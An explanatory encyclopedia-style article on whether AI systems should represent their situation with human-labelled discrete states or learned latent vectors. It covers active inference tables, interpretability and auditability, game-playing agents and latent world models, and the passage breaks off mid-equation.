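# Human-labelled discrete states and learned latent representations in AI systems

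## Two ways to describe a situation to a machine

In artificial intelligence, a state is what a system represents about its situation at one moment. A chess program's state is the position of the pieces and whose turn it is. A robot's state might be the angles of its joints and the position of the cup it has to pick up. A system that plans or predicts needs such a description because its raw input (camera frames, sound, sensor readings) includes much that is irrelevant to the task, such as shadows, texture and noise. People can write the description as a list of named situations or quantities, or the system can learn it in training as vectors of numbers that nobody named. The choice affects how well the system works and how much others can find out afterwards about what it did.

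The state space is the set of all states the system can represent. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes the usual formal setting, the Markov decision process. The system takes an action a in state s, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). These probabilities make up the transition rule, and a separate rule, the policy, determines the action. The formalism doesn't specify what s should contain. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) defines the state of the world by what matters to the task, so a self-driving car's state includes other road users and a table-clearing robot's includes the dishes. People can decide what matters or leave it to training, and most arguments about states start with that choice.

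The system also rarely observes the whole state. For example, a patient behind a closed bathroom door may set off no sensor for twenty minutes. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, therefore writes the state as z = φ(h), where h lists all past observations and actions and φ is the function that summarises them. Designers can write φ by hand or have a network learn it.

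### A patient at home

A system that monitors a patient at home might have motion sensors in the rooms, a mat under the mattress and a way to call a carer. The labelled version of this system describes the patient by three state factors: activity (asleep, resting, moving), place (bedroom, kitchen, bathroom, elsewhere) and distress (calm, distressed). That makes 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 states, one of which is "moving, kitchen, distressed". A designer can print the whole state space on one page and write beside each state what the system should do. When the sensor readings are ambiguous, the system can represent the patient's state as a belief, which is a probability distribution over the 24 states. It might assign 0.7 to "resting, bathroom, calm" and spread the rest over the others.

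*The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) describes a device much like this that talks people through five named steps, from turning on the water to drying their hands. A camera tracks the hands and towel, one component computes a belief over the named states, and a policy that the researchers call "essentially a lookup table" turns that belief into an action: a spoken prompt, a video, a call to the caregiver, or nothing. In an eight-week trial with six care-home residents, raters considered 78% of the device's actions clinically correct.

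Somebody still has to decide what a label such as "distressed" means. In *An interpretable machine learning tool for in-home monitoring of agitation episodes*, Bafaloukou, Schalkamp and colleagues (2025) labelled agitation in 63 people with dementia by having trained staff contact carers or participants every week and mark it as present or absent. The staff used criteria that included restlessness, irritability and resistance to care, and marked agitation as present in 242 weeks and absent in 270. Each mark covers eight days, so it doesn't show whether the agitation lasted an evening or the whole week. The researchers also had to decide how to label places, and mapped each household's own room names onto lounge, kitchen, bathroom and bedroom.

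The learned version of the patient system has no such list. It stores a latent vector of, say, 256 numbers, which a part of the network called the encoder computes from the sensor readings. The latent space is the set of all vectors the encoder can produce. Training adjusts the encoder until its vectors serve some measurable goal, such as predicting the next hour of readings. Nobody decides that number 41 stands for distress, and it probably stands for nothing in particular. In *The Latent Space*, a survey of language models, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that single dimensions of such vectors do not correspond straightforwardly to features that people recognise.

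In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) trained a model of this kind on data from Apple watches and phones. The input is a week of hourly values for 27 named quantities, such as step count, resting heart rate and walking speed. Each quantity has a second column that flags missing values, so the input forms a grid of 168 rows and 54 columns. The network turns this grid into one unlabelled vector. It was trained to give similar vectors to different weeks of the same person's life.

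The researchers then fitted a simple linear model to the vectors to pick out weeks with a respiratory infection. It scored 0.749 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A linear model that used the averages and spreads of the same 27 quantities, plus age, sex and body mass index, scored 0.632. So the vectors kept useful information that those named summaries lost.

That result doesn't show that learned states are richer in general. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) warns that a latent state may hold exactly what the training goal needs and drop the physical variables a person would use to judge whether a prediction is plausible. Kim seems right that a state is better when it keeps the information its task requires, and that keeping more doesn't in itself make it better.

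### Two questions inside one contrast

People who work on these systems often describe the choice as "explicit versus latent". For instance, Oh lists "explicit state variables versus learned latent representations" as one axis of design. The phrase combines two questions: whether people or training fixed the meaning of the state, and whether the state is discrete (one item from a finite list) or continuous (a point on a scale or in a space).

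Readability and discreteness are separate properties, and a representation can easily have one without the other. They look like a single property because they occur together in familiar cases. Yu and colleagues compare the text a language model writes, which is both readable and discrete, with the vectors inside the model, which are neither, but they still treat readability and discreteness as separate contrasts.

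The temperature of the patient's bedroom is continuous, but people readily understand what 19.5 degrees means. Bafaloukou and colleagues fed indoor temperature and light into their model alongside the activity data. In robotics, Zhang and colleagues describe a class of models whose states are physical quantities of this sort, such as position, velocity, mass and friction.

A network can also make its learned representation discrete by rounding each latent vector to the nearest entry in a codebook, a finite list of vectors that it may have learned too. The patient's state is then "code 317", which is as discrete as "asleep" but means nothing to a carer. In *Emergence of Machine Language*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had two networks invent a code without any human-supplied meanings. One network saw a picture and sent a string of symbols, and the other used the string to pick that picture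 out of five and redraw it. On photographs of animals, the second network picked correctly about 77% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

| | Discrete | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| People fixed the meaning | A hand-written state table: "asleep, bedroom, calm", or the handwashing steps of Mihailidis and colleagues | A named quantity: a bedroom at 19.5 degrees, or the velocities and masses described by Zhang and colleagues |
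| Training fixed the meaning | A learned codebook: "code 317"; the symbol strings of Wang and colleagues are a close relative | An ordinary latent vector: 256 unnamed numbers, or the weekly vector of Erturk and colleagues |

There is some direct evidence that a representation does not have to be discrete for a person to read information out of it. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, examined two networks that had learned to simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS uses discrete tokens, while DIAMOND uses continuous values. Simple linear formulas, fitted afterwards to the internal values, recovered the positions of objects and the score from both networks. This evidence is limited to two small games.

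The line between the table's rows is not sharp, because a system can combine labels defined by people with a detector produced by training. Zhang and colleagues describe robots whose state is a set of yes-or-no facts, where a neural network computes whether each fact holds in the scene. In the patient system, people could likewise define "asleep" and a trained classifier could apply the label to the sensor readings, sometimes wrongly. Such a state belongs in the top row, because the row depends on who defined the state's meaning. A belief over the 24 labelled states also belongs there, even though it is a vector of continuous numbers, because each number corresponds to a labelled state.

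### A readable state and a readable rule

Suppose the log of the patient system shows "asleep, bedroom, calm" at 3.10 in the morning, with a forecast of 0.4 for "moving, kitchen, distressed" ten minutes later. Both states are in plain English, but if a neural network computed the 0.4, the log doesn't show why it wasn't 0.1. *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes models like this, which have symbolic states but use a network to compute the next one, from two other kinds. In one, vectors represent the states and network weights represent the transition rule, so neither is readable. In the other, which includes the paper's own program, the Apperception Engine, the states and the transition rule are both written in symbols. A rule in its notation can specify that anything on now will be off at the next step, and a reader who thinks the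 rule is false can point to it.

A plain table of probabilities falls somewhere between these classes. For 24 states, the patient system would need 24 × 24 = 576 transition probabilities for each action. Every entry has a clear meaning, and an auditor could compare it with the records, but the table doesn't show why an entry has its value.

Evans and colleagues leave out the reverse case, a readable rule that uses unreadable variables. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) covers it by separating the interpretability of a model's structure from that of the variables it uses. For example, the rule "Call the carer if number 41 exceeds 0.7" is simple, but it doesn't help a carer who doesn't know what number 41 tracks.

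Oh uses "explicit" in another sense, for a model of the world whose transition rule is a separate component that can be run forward to simulate the future. Dreamer, a family of learning agents, has an explicit model in this sense, although its states are latent vectors and its transition rule is a neural network. "Labelled" is therefore a less ambiguous word for a state that people have named.

### Understanding a system and checking it

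Interpretability is how well a person can understand what a system represents and why it acts. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US standards agency NIST that is now under revision, links transparency to what happened in a system, explainability to how it reached a decision, and interpretability to why it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user. These distinctions are a fair guide to how the terms are used, but they don't provide a way to test a system.

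*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that compares two results. For the first, the patient system produces an output from an input, and that output is translated into words. For the second, the input is translated into words, and the carer says what should follow. If the two results match for every input, the system is interpretable to that carer. On this definition, interpretability is relative to a user, since a system may be interpretable to a nurse but not to a neighbour. It also comes in degrees, since the results may match for only some inputs.

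The full test takes 24 comparisons for a policy that gives one action for each of the 24 states. A policy that works directly from an image of ten by ten black-or-white pixels needs 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Barbiero and colleagues prove that a small set of variables can make the check manageable if those variables keep the information the task needs and their translation into human terms is sound. Naming the variables does not guarantee either condition. The 24 comparisons also check only the step from state to action, not the step from sensors to state.

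Auditability is how far an outsider can check a system's record, description and behaviour against evidence. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define it as the capacity for systematic, independent evaluation against standards set in advance, whether or not the system is transparent or explainable. Documentation, logs and access to data make this evaluation possible, and Article 12 of the EU AI Act already requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) starts from a claim a firm might make in its documents, such as "a person approves every external email". The auditor fixes the claim before reading any record, then looks for the evidence it requires. If any is missing, the claim stays undecidable.

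For the patient system, an auditor might check the claim that it called a carer within five minutes whenever the patient was in distress. A 24-state version that keeps no log could be easy to understand and still leave the auditor without the evidence to check this. A latent version with a complete record of its calls could let the auditor check the claim against a nurse's independent notes, without understanding any of the 256 numbers. Verma and colleagues count explainability as a help to auditors, but a system can be explainable without being auditable, and vice versa. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) splits auditability into six properties, each with its own test.

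### From symbols to learned features

Early artificial intelligence used symbols that people wrote by hand. According to Wang and colleagues, logical symbols dominated the field in the twentieth century, and neural networks with continuous features then overtook them on accuracy. Not every project followed that order. The first version of the handwashing device combined neural networks with a hard-coded list of steps, and its makers later moved to a formal model with named states, and then to beliefs over those states. Kim's chronology of systems that learn a model of their surroundings begins in 2018 with networks trained to reconstruct images pixel by pixel. From 2020 it includes networks such as MuZero, which keep only what matters for choosing actions. From 2022 it includes networks such as IRIS, which returned to discrete states by predicting discrete tokens, but without human labels.

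There are now five positions on this choice. The first is that people should define and label the states, and the second is that training should produce a continuous latent space whose contents people leave alone. The other three are mixtures. A network can learn its own finite set of codes, designers can make a learned network pass through a layer of labelled concepts, or they can train a latent space freely and look for readable meanings in it afterwards. Advocates of these positions disagree mainly about whether named states make a system auditable and how much is lost when experience has to fit a fixed set of categories.

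## States defined and labelled by people

Designers who write the list of states know what every number in the system means before it runs. People who favour this approach argue that outsiders can then check a decision against the system's tables. They also argue that the approach often reduces performance only slightly, because whoever chose the states has already worked out much of what matters.

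The most developed version comes from active inference, a framework from theoretical neuroscience that uses one probability model both to interpret observations and to choose actions. In its discrete form, the model is a partially observable Markov decision process. Unlike in an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent never observes the state itself, only signals that depend on it.

### Four tables

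An agent of this kind stores its model in four tables, called A, B, C and D. Table A, the likelihood, gives the probability of each observation in each state, such as the probability of a raised voice when the patient is distressed. Table B gives the transition probabilities between states, with a separate set for each action. Each column of A and B is a probability distribution, so it sums to one. Table D gives the probability of each state before any observation. *Active Digital Twins via Active Inference* (Torzoni, Maisto and colleagues, 2025) sets up tables like these for a simulated railway bridge, where the hidden state includes whether there is damage, where it is and how severe it is.

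Table C holds the agent's preferences, which rank observations rather than states. A designer can't write "the patient is calm" into C, only something that a sensor can register, such as a quiet room. A microphone also registers a quiet room when the patient has fainted. *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) treats C as the agent's desires. Because the agent stores these separately from its beliefs, an observer can tell whether an odd action came from a mistaken belief or a strange goal.

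People define the states, but an agent can start with rough guesses for the transition probabilities in B and then adjust them by counting the transitions it observes.

### A raised voice

At each step the agent uses B to carry its previous belief forward and then uses A to correct the result with the new observation. In symbols,

q(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) q(s)

where q is the belief, o is the new observation, and the sign ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they sum to one.

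Say a microphone in the patient's home picks up a raised voice. To keep the arithmetic short, take only the distress factor, and let 0.1 be the belief in distress carried forward from the step before. Table A gives a raised voice a probability of 0.8 if the patient is distressed and 0.2 if the patient is calm. The agent multiplies each belief by the matching entry:

- distressed: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08
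- calm: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

The products sum to 0.26, so the new belief in distress is 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31. A raised voice is four times as probable from a distressed patient, but the belief stays below one half because the patient was probably calm before the sound. A second raised voice would increase it to 0.64, assuming the two sounds are independent evidence. They aren't independent if both have the same other cause, such as the patient shouting at a football match.

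To choose an action, the agent runs the model forward. For each candidate action (or sequence of actions), B predicts the states that would follow and A predicts what the sensors would then register. The agent scores the prediction with a quantity called expected free energy,

G = − (expected preference) − (expected information gain)

and takes the action with the lowest G. The expected preference is the average score that C gives to the predicted observations. The expected information gain is how much those observations would, on average, reduce the agent's uncertainty about the state.

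The patient system might be able to wait, call the carer or play a recorded question, "Are you all right?" Its preferences might make an unanswered episode of distress four times as bad as a needless call. In that case, ignoring the value of information, calling is better than waiting whenever the agent's belief that the patient is in distress is above 0.2, so at 0.31 it calls.

The information term can make the agent ask first. If the patient's answer is right nine times out of ten, asking removes about 0.46 bits of uncertainty on average at a belief of 0.31, but only about 0.02 bits at a belief of 0.01. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. An agent with a mild preference against disturbing people will therefore tend to ask when it is uncertain and keep quiet otherwise, without needing a separate rule for asking.

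Expected free energy is part of an ambitious theory of brains and living things, but a designer can use the tables without accepting that theory. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2026) shows that an agent with the same kind of discrete model can choose actions by minimising a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The quantity it minimises differs from one version of expected free energy by a single term.

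### What an auditor can do with the tables

The log of the episode would show a call to the carer and a belief in distress of 0.31. An auditor can trace the call back to four numbers: the prior of 0.1, the two likelihoods, and the cost ratio from C. Each has a meaning that somebody can dispute. For instance, the patient's daughter might point out that her father is hard of hearing and talks loudly even when he is content. The auditor changes the entry for a raised voice in a calm patient from 0.2 to 0.4 and reruns the step. The belief falls to 0.18, below the threshold of 0.2, and the agent doesn't call. So the call depended on that entry, and the auditor knows which recordings to collect to find its correct value.

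Wilson and colleagues generalise this into a chain that runs from the belief update to the scoring of actions, the choice of a plan and the action. An observer can recover every link. They add that when such an agent behaves unexpectedly, the fault must lie in its beliefs, preferences or model, because the decision procedure is fixed. If the code is correct, this narrows the search considerably. But this argument rests on how the agent is built. They illustrate it with a small maze with three actions, which doesn't test whether people who have the tables find faults faster or avoid the ways in which explanations of such agents fail.

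An auditor can also check a safety rule against the whole state space. For example, the rule "never wait when the patient is distressed in the bathroom" covers three of the 24 states, one for each activity, and the auditor can compute the scores of calling and waiting in all three. The agent acts on beliefs, of which there are infinitely many, but the expected preference for an action is a weighted average over states. If calling scores better than waiting in each of the three states, it therefore also scores better for every belief that assigns probability only to those states.

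This guarantee no longer holds when the information term is included, because that term isn't a weighted average. Designers who want the guarantee have to leave the term out or add a separate rule.

### How the tables grow

All of this is easy with 24 states, because a person can read the 576 transition entries for an action in an afternoon. If the designers add ten yes/no factors, such as whether the television is on, whether the patient has eaten and whether a visitor is present, the number of states rises to 24 × 2¹⁰ = 24,576, and the table for a single action grows to about 604 million entries. Nobody will read a table that large, and no patient could supply the data for it. At one transition a minute, recording 604 million transitions would take more than 1,100 years.

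The usual remedy is to give the agent a separate transition table for each state factor, as Torzoni and colleagues do for their bridge. Activity then needs 3 × 3 = 9 entries, place needs 16, distress needs 4, and the ten new factors need 4 each, for a total of 69 entries per action instead of 604 million.

The saving relies on the strong assumption that, once the action is fixed, each factor's next value depends only on its own present value. This is false for the patient, since a sleeping person doesn't walk to the kitchen. Designers can relax this assumption by letting one factor depend on another. If the next place depends on the present place and activity, its table grows from 16 entries to 48. If the next level of distress depends on present distress and place, its table grows from 4 entries to 16. With both changes, the total is 113 entries, which is still very small.

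But someone has to decide which of these links to include. An auditor can overlook a missing link more easily than a wrong number, because there is no entry to read.

Factoring the tables doesn't fully factor the belief. Suppose that either distress or the television can produce a raised voice. Once the microphone picks up a raised voice, the two factors become dependent, because distress is less likely if the television is on. Many agents ignore this dependence and keep a separate belief for each factor, an approximation called mean field. This keeps the computation fast, but the beliefs in the log may be unreasonable in combination even when each is reasonable by itself.

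Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues (2026), in *One Agent per Zone*, show how far these economies can go in a working controller. They gave each of 15 zones in a simulated office building its own active inference agent with four labelled factors:

- the zone's temperature, in 19 bins
- occupancy, yes or no
- the outdoor temperature, in five bins
- a hidden "disturbance", in five bins

Together these factors make 950 states, so a full transition table would need 902,500 entries for each of the agent's 25 actions. With factored tables, all 15 agents run at once on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and typically answer in about a quarter of a second. However, binning discards any differences between values in the same bin.

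No sensor measures the disturbance factor. The agent updates its belief about the factor whenever a zone is warmer or cooler than predicted, so the value can reflect the effect of a neighbouring zone, an open window or a badly set table in the agent's model. An auditor can read the exact value without knowing what caused it.

### Rules in place of numbers

Even a small table lists numbers without the reasons for them. Evans and colleagues' Apperception Engine replaces the numbers with rules. It takes a sequence of sensor readings and searches for a theory that reproduces them.

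A theory has four parts: the types of object, the facts that hold at the start, a set of rules, and constraints that rule out certain combinations. For the patient, a rule might be that anyone who is distressed and in the bathroom at one step is moving at the next. A constraint might be that a person is in exactly one room. Every fact persists until a new fact contradicts it, so the theory doesn't have to state what stays the same. Rules can't mention individuals and must hold for every object of a type, so the program can't explain a sequence by listing exceptions.

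The engine can also posit objects and properties that no sensor registers, where these help to explain the readings. This weakens the link between symbols and human labels, because people have not named the invented properties and a reader has to work out from the rules what each one stands for. Evans and colleagues concede that logic programs become less readable as they grow and contain more invented terms, but they expect even a large program to be easier to understand than a large array of numbers.

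They tested the engine on simple grid simulations, rhythms and nursery tunes, sequence puzzles from intelligence tests, tasks that combine several senses, and tasks in which objects pass out of sight. It clearly outperformed the neural networks they compared it with, and it reached human level on the sequence puzzles. The comparison dates from 2020, and each sequence contained less than 300 bits of data. People had also divided the readings into discrete symbols beforehand and, for the letter puzzles, supplied the order of the alphabet.

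A patient would be harder to model. The engine's rules are deterministic, so they cannot express probabilities, such as a 5% chance of an event, and Evans and colleagues left actions for later work.

### Whether readable models have to be less accurate

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful named features. Her argument challenges the assumption that readability reduces accuracy, which leads many engineers to choose learned models despite the benefits of readable ones. A readable model may even end up more accurate over a whole project, because people can see what is wrong with it, fix the data and try again. One of Rudin's examples was COMPAS, a commercial score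 that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. A list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS.

Rudin also argued more generally that, for many data sets, a large number of quite different models reach almost the same accuracy, and that such a large set probably includes at least one model people can understand. This argument doesn't provide a way to find that model, and Rudin acknowledged that the search can be computationally hard and can need expert knowledge of the field.

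Rudin's argument is strongest for tables of named features and much weaker for raw pixels or sound, which somebody first has to turn into features. Her evidence also mostly concerned one-off predictions, whereas a state has to support a series of predictions and actions.

Later evidence is mixed even within that scope. Erturk and colleagues used watch data made up entirely of named quantities, and their learned vectors still outperformed simple summaries of those quantities. This is a reason not to assume that readable models perform as well as learned ones, but it doesn't show that they can't, because averages and spreads are a crude summary of a week's data and a better readable model may exist.

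The building controller is more relevant to the question because it acts over time and all its factors have labels. Kasnesis and colleagues compared it with fleets of neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, a method of learning from rewards by trial and error. They tested every controller on five simulated years of weather not used in training. The table shows the labelled agents, the best network fleet (which had the same electricity meters) and two sets of hand-written rules. The comfort score is 1 when every occupied zone stays inside its temperature band.

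| Controller | Highest power draw (kW) | Comfort score | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled agents | 88.3 | 0.912 | $55,400 |
| Neural networks with the same meters | 97.0 | 0.926 | $55,900 |
| Rules that heat or cool in advance | 90.9 | 0.946 | $61,100 |
| Rules that only react | 93.8 | 0.916 | $53,700 |

The labelled agents kept the peak lower than the networks did, at slightly lower cost and with slightly less comfort. They had adapted for only five simulated years, while the networks had trained for 50. These results are decent support for Rudin's claim on a problem where engineers already know which quantities matter, although Kasnesis and colleagues trained each version of the networks only once.

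The result also has limits that have little to do with neural networks. Simple rules gave either more comfort or a lower bill. In a hot climate, the labelled agents had the worst comfort score of any controller (0.798) when their learning was switched off. A separate safety rule overrode them whenever a zone was more than 2 °C outside its band, which happened in about 4.4% of decisions.

### Games from pixels

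Video games are a harder test, because the system has to find the state in an image. In *AXIOM*, Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025) built a game-playing active inference agent that uses no neural network. It divides each frame into objects and describes every object by ten numbers whose meaning people fixed in advance: position, velocity, colour, width, height and time out of sight. Yes/no variables record whether the object is present and whether it is moving.

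AXIOM learns the rest. It sorts objects into types by colour and shape, and builds a library of simple motions, adding a new one whenever the existing ones fit an event poorly. Every 500 frames it tries to merge its rules about interactions, which lets it generalise from a few lost balls to the whole bottom edge of the screen. Nobody specified the motions it learns, though people can recognise some of them, such as a ball in free flight.

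Heins and colleagues compared AXIOM with DreamerV3, a version of the Dreamer agent that learns its own latent states, on ten simple games. Each agent played for 10,000 steps. The scores are total rewards, averaged over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 60 |
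| Gold | 190 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −55 |

AXIOM is ahead on seven games, level on one and behind on two. Its leads on Bounce and Impact are small compared with the variation between runs, but its leads on Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt are large. Heins and colleagues write that AXIOM matched or beat its rivals on every game, which doesn't fit their figures for Cross and Drive.

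The test was extended to 100,000 steps on two games, Hunt and Gold. DreamerV3 was still close to random play on Hunt, and on Gold it improved but levelled off below what AXIOM had reached in a tenth of the time. AXIOM has at most 1.6 million parameters, while DreamerV3 has 420 million.

The named variables let people help the agent directly. When the researchers changed the colours of all the objects halfway through a game, AXIOM treated them as new types and its score dipped. The researchers then told it that colours might change, so that it would identify objects by shape alone, and its score no longer dipped. There is no obvious way to give DreamerV3 the same hint.

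This is probably the best single result for human-defined states, but the games suit the method. The same team designed them, with single-colour shapes that move smoothly and rarely interact, and these features match AXIOM's built-in assumptions. Heins and colleagues say that people engineered those assumptions, and they leave Atari games and Minecraft to future work. Dreamer 4, a learned model introduced by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, has already learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recorded play. AXIOM's advantage is in how fast it learns a simple world, and nobody has shown that this carries over to a complicated one.

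### World models written as code

Another way to extend the approach is to have a language model write the program that predicts how the state changes. The state is still a list of named objects with named attributes. This already works very well for games with known rules. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports that a language model wrote programs for tic-tac-toe and Connect Four from their rules and some sample games, and that the programs predicted every tested move correctly. A standard search procedure using the Connect Four program then beat the same language model, playing directly, by 29 games to 1.

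Atari games are harder because nobody hands over the rules. In *PoE-World* (2025), Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues had a language model write hundreds of short Python programs, each covering one regularity. One might predict that a player who touches a skull dies, and another that pressing left on a platform moves the player left at a certain speed. The system combines them by multiplication,

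p(next) ∝ p₁(next)^θ₁ × p₂(next)^θ₂ × …

where each p is one program's prediction and each θ is a weight fitted to the data. A program with no view on some attribute spreads its probability evenly and so has no effect on it. The system deletes programs whose weights fall too low.

The PoE-World agent learned each game from a demonstration of under 1,000 frames and at most 3,000 steps of play. In Pong, where a game ends at 21 points, it lost by 12 points on average. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that builds no world model, lost by 21 after 100,000 steps but won by 17 after 20 million. In Montezuma's Revenge, a maze game with very rare rewards, the PoE-World agent collected the first key and scored 100, while PPO scored nothing even after 20 million steps. The planner succeeded in getting the key in five of nine tries.

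Piriyakulkij and colleagues didn't test DreamerV3, and PPO is a poor substitute for it when data are scarce. In separate experiments, DreamerV3 won at Pong by 8 points after 100,000 frames. So the programs learn from much less data, but learned world models overtake them well before 20 million steps, at least in Pong.

In PoE-World, a language model writes the programs, but their input depends on human work. The programs receive a list of objects with categories, bounding boxes and velocities from an existing object detector. The detector was unreliable, so Piriyakulkij and colleagues patched it by hand for each game, which they say made it infeasible to cover the full set of Atari games.

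A model made of programs may also be only partly readable. The model for Montezuma's Revenge is more than 4,000 lines long. An auditor can read any one of its programs, but a prediction depends on the weighted product of many.

The system also learns hard constraints that exclude physically impossible scenes. When the researchers removed these constraints, the share of correct predictions fell only from 31% to 30%, but planning successes in Montezuma's Revenge fell from five of nine to two. A model's accuracy at predicting the next frame can therefore be a poor guide to how useful it is for planning.

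In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) went back to using a single complete program for each game. They scored a prediction as correct only if it placed the player at exactly the right pixel after an action held for several frames. On Montezuma's Revenge, their program predicted correctly for 48.7% of the actions the agent chose, compared with 0.3% for PoE-World. The agent reached five of eight subgoals.

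The gap is large, but the comparison isn't quite like for like. PoE-World's own planner was too slow for the test, so Dong and colleagues used their planner with PoE-World's predictions. Their test also returned the agent to its last successful checkpoint after a failure. PoE-World still predicted better in one test on another game, Alien.

Mind-Studio's programs also start from more human knowledge than PoE-World's. Besides the object list, the language model receives a "skill file" that describes the object types, legal actions, game conventions and fixed layout of the scene, including where the walls are. The file can also state the goal. Software can extract some of the layout from screenshots.

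This makes it hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from readable states and how much from people pointing out what to look at. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025) comes close to separating the two. For each Atari game, the researchers marked the important objects in about six to twelve frames, and a pretrained vision network then tracked those objects through play. Each object was represented as a vector of unnamed numbers, so people chose the objects but did not label their states.

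After 100,000 frames of play, this raised the average score of STORM, a learned world model, from 114% of human level to 135%. Nearly all the gain came from the 13 games in which the vision network could reliably find every object that mattered. The average rose from 148% to 186% in those games, and from 81% to 83% in the other 13. The same method raised DreamerV3's average from 107% to 119%. Systems whose states people can't read can therefore gain at least some of the advantage of human-defined states.

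## Continuous latent spaces learned from data

Designers of labelled states have to know in advance which distinctions matter. A designer who didn't think of a visitor, or of a patient who talks loudly because he is hard of hearing, leaves no state for either. Proponents of learned latent spaces argue that training can find such distinctions in unlabelled recordings, and that these recordings are plentiful. One method can also serve many settings. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to patch an object detector for each game, whereas DreamerV3 trained stably in more than 150 environments without manual tuning, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

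### How prediction error shapes an encoder

An encoder starts with random weights, so its first vectors are meaningless. At each training step, the encoder turns the current observation into a vector z, and another network, the predictor, uses z and the chosen action to predict what comes next. The training program measures the prediction error. It then calculates whether a small increase in each weight of both networks would raise or lower the error, and adjusts the weight in the direction that lowers it.

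Suppose the encoder in the patient system gives the same vector to a patient who is asleep and to one who is lying awake, because the mattress mat registers the same pressure. Over the next ten minutes, the hall sensor fires 0 times if he was asleep and 10 times if he was awake. The predictor must make the same forecast for both. If the two cases are equally common, its best forecast is 5, and the squared error is 25 every time. A change in the weights that moves the two vectors apart, perhaps by using a slight difference in breathing rhythm, allows a better forecast. Training therefore favours that change, and the encoder learns to separate sleep from wakefulness without human labels for either.

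Random noise in a sensor doesn't affect later readings, so training a model to predict those readings puts little pressure on it to encode the noise. The same training can also discard information that people care about, such as whether a patient is quietly miserable or content, if both states lead to almost the same readings over the next hour.

In many recent systems, the target of the prediction is the encoder's own vector for the next observation, z′. This creates a loophole: if the encoder gives every observation the same vector, the prediction is always right and the vectors are useless. Researchers call this collapse. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, prevent it with a second term in the quantity that training minimises:

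loss = ‖ẑ′ − z′‖² + λ × SIGReg(Z)

Here ẑ′ is the predicted vector, Z is a batch of encoded vectors and λ is a weight, set to 0.1. SIGReg projects the batch onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the distribution of values along each direction is from a bell curve, so a batch of identical vectors gets a very large penalty.

Their model learned only from camera frames and actions, and summarises each frame in 192 numbers. In a simulated task where an agent pushes a block across a flat surface, the researchers fitted linear formulas after training to estimate the block's position and angle from these numbers. The estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with the block's position and 0.90 with its angle. The model's prediction error rose sharply when an object suddenly jumped to another place, but a sudden change of colour had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. So the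 encoder had learned distinctions that matter for prediction, though in simple scenes with little to predict except where things are.

### Many features in the same numbers

Networks usually learn a distributed representation, in which each feature is a pattern across many numbers, each of which contributes to many features. The block's angle can therefore be recovered from the 192 numbers even if no single number is the angle.

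Two numbers are enough to see how this works. Let distress be the direction (0.8, 0.6) and movement the direction (−0.6, 0.8). A patient with distress 1 and movement 0.5 then has the vector

1 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.5 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.5, 1.0)

Multiplying this vector by the distress direction, number by number, and adding the results gives 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, which is the correct distress level. The first number, 0.5, is not enough to determine the distress level, because a motionless patient with distress 0.625 has the same first number.

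Features spread out like this partly because the loss doesn't favour aligning each one with a single number. Rotating every vector in the latent space and adjusting the predictor to match would leave the distances between predictions and targets unchanged, and a round cloud of vectors would stay round. The loss in *LeWorldModel* would therefore be essentially the same, although other details of a network can favour some axes.

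Sharing also lets a network store more than 256 features in 256 numbers. A space of 256 numbers has only 256 directions that are exactly at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly so. The network can store features along these directions with little interference, as long as few of the features are active at once.

A predictor that reads the whole latent vector can learn the links between factors from data. This is an advantage over factored tables, whose designers have to choose the links by hand. However, nobody can inspect the learned links one at a time.

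### Memory and uncertainty in the Dreamer line

A single frame rarely shows everything that matters, so a latent state also needs memory. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced the design on which the first three Dreamer agents build, the recurrent state-space model. It splits the state into a deterministic part h and a random part z. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026),

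hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

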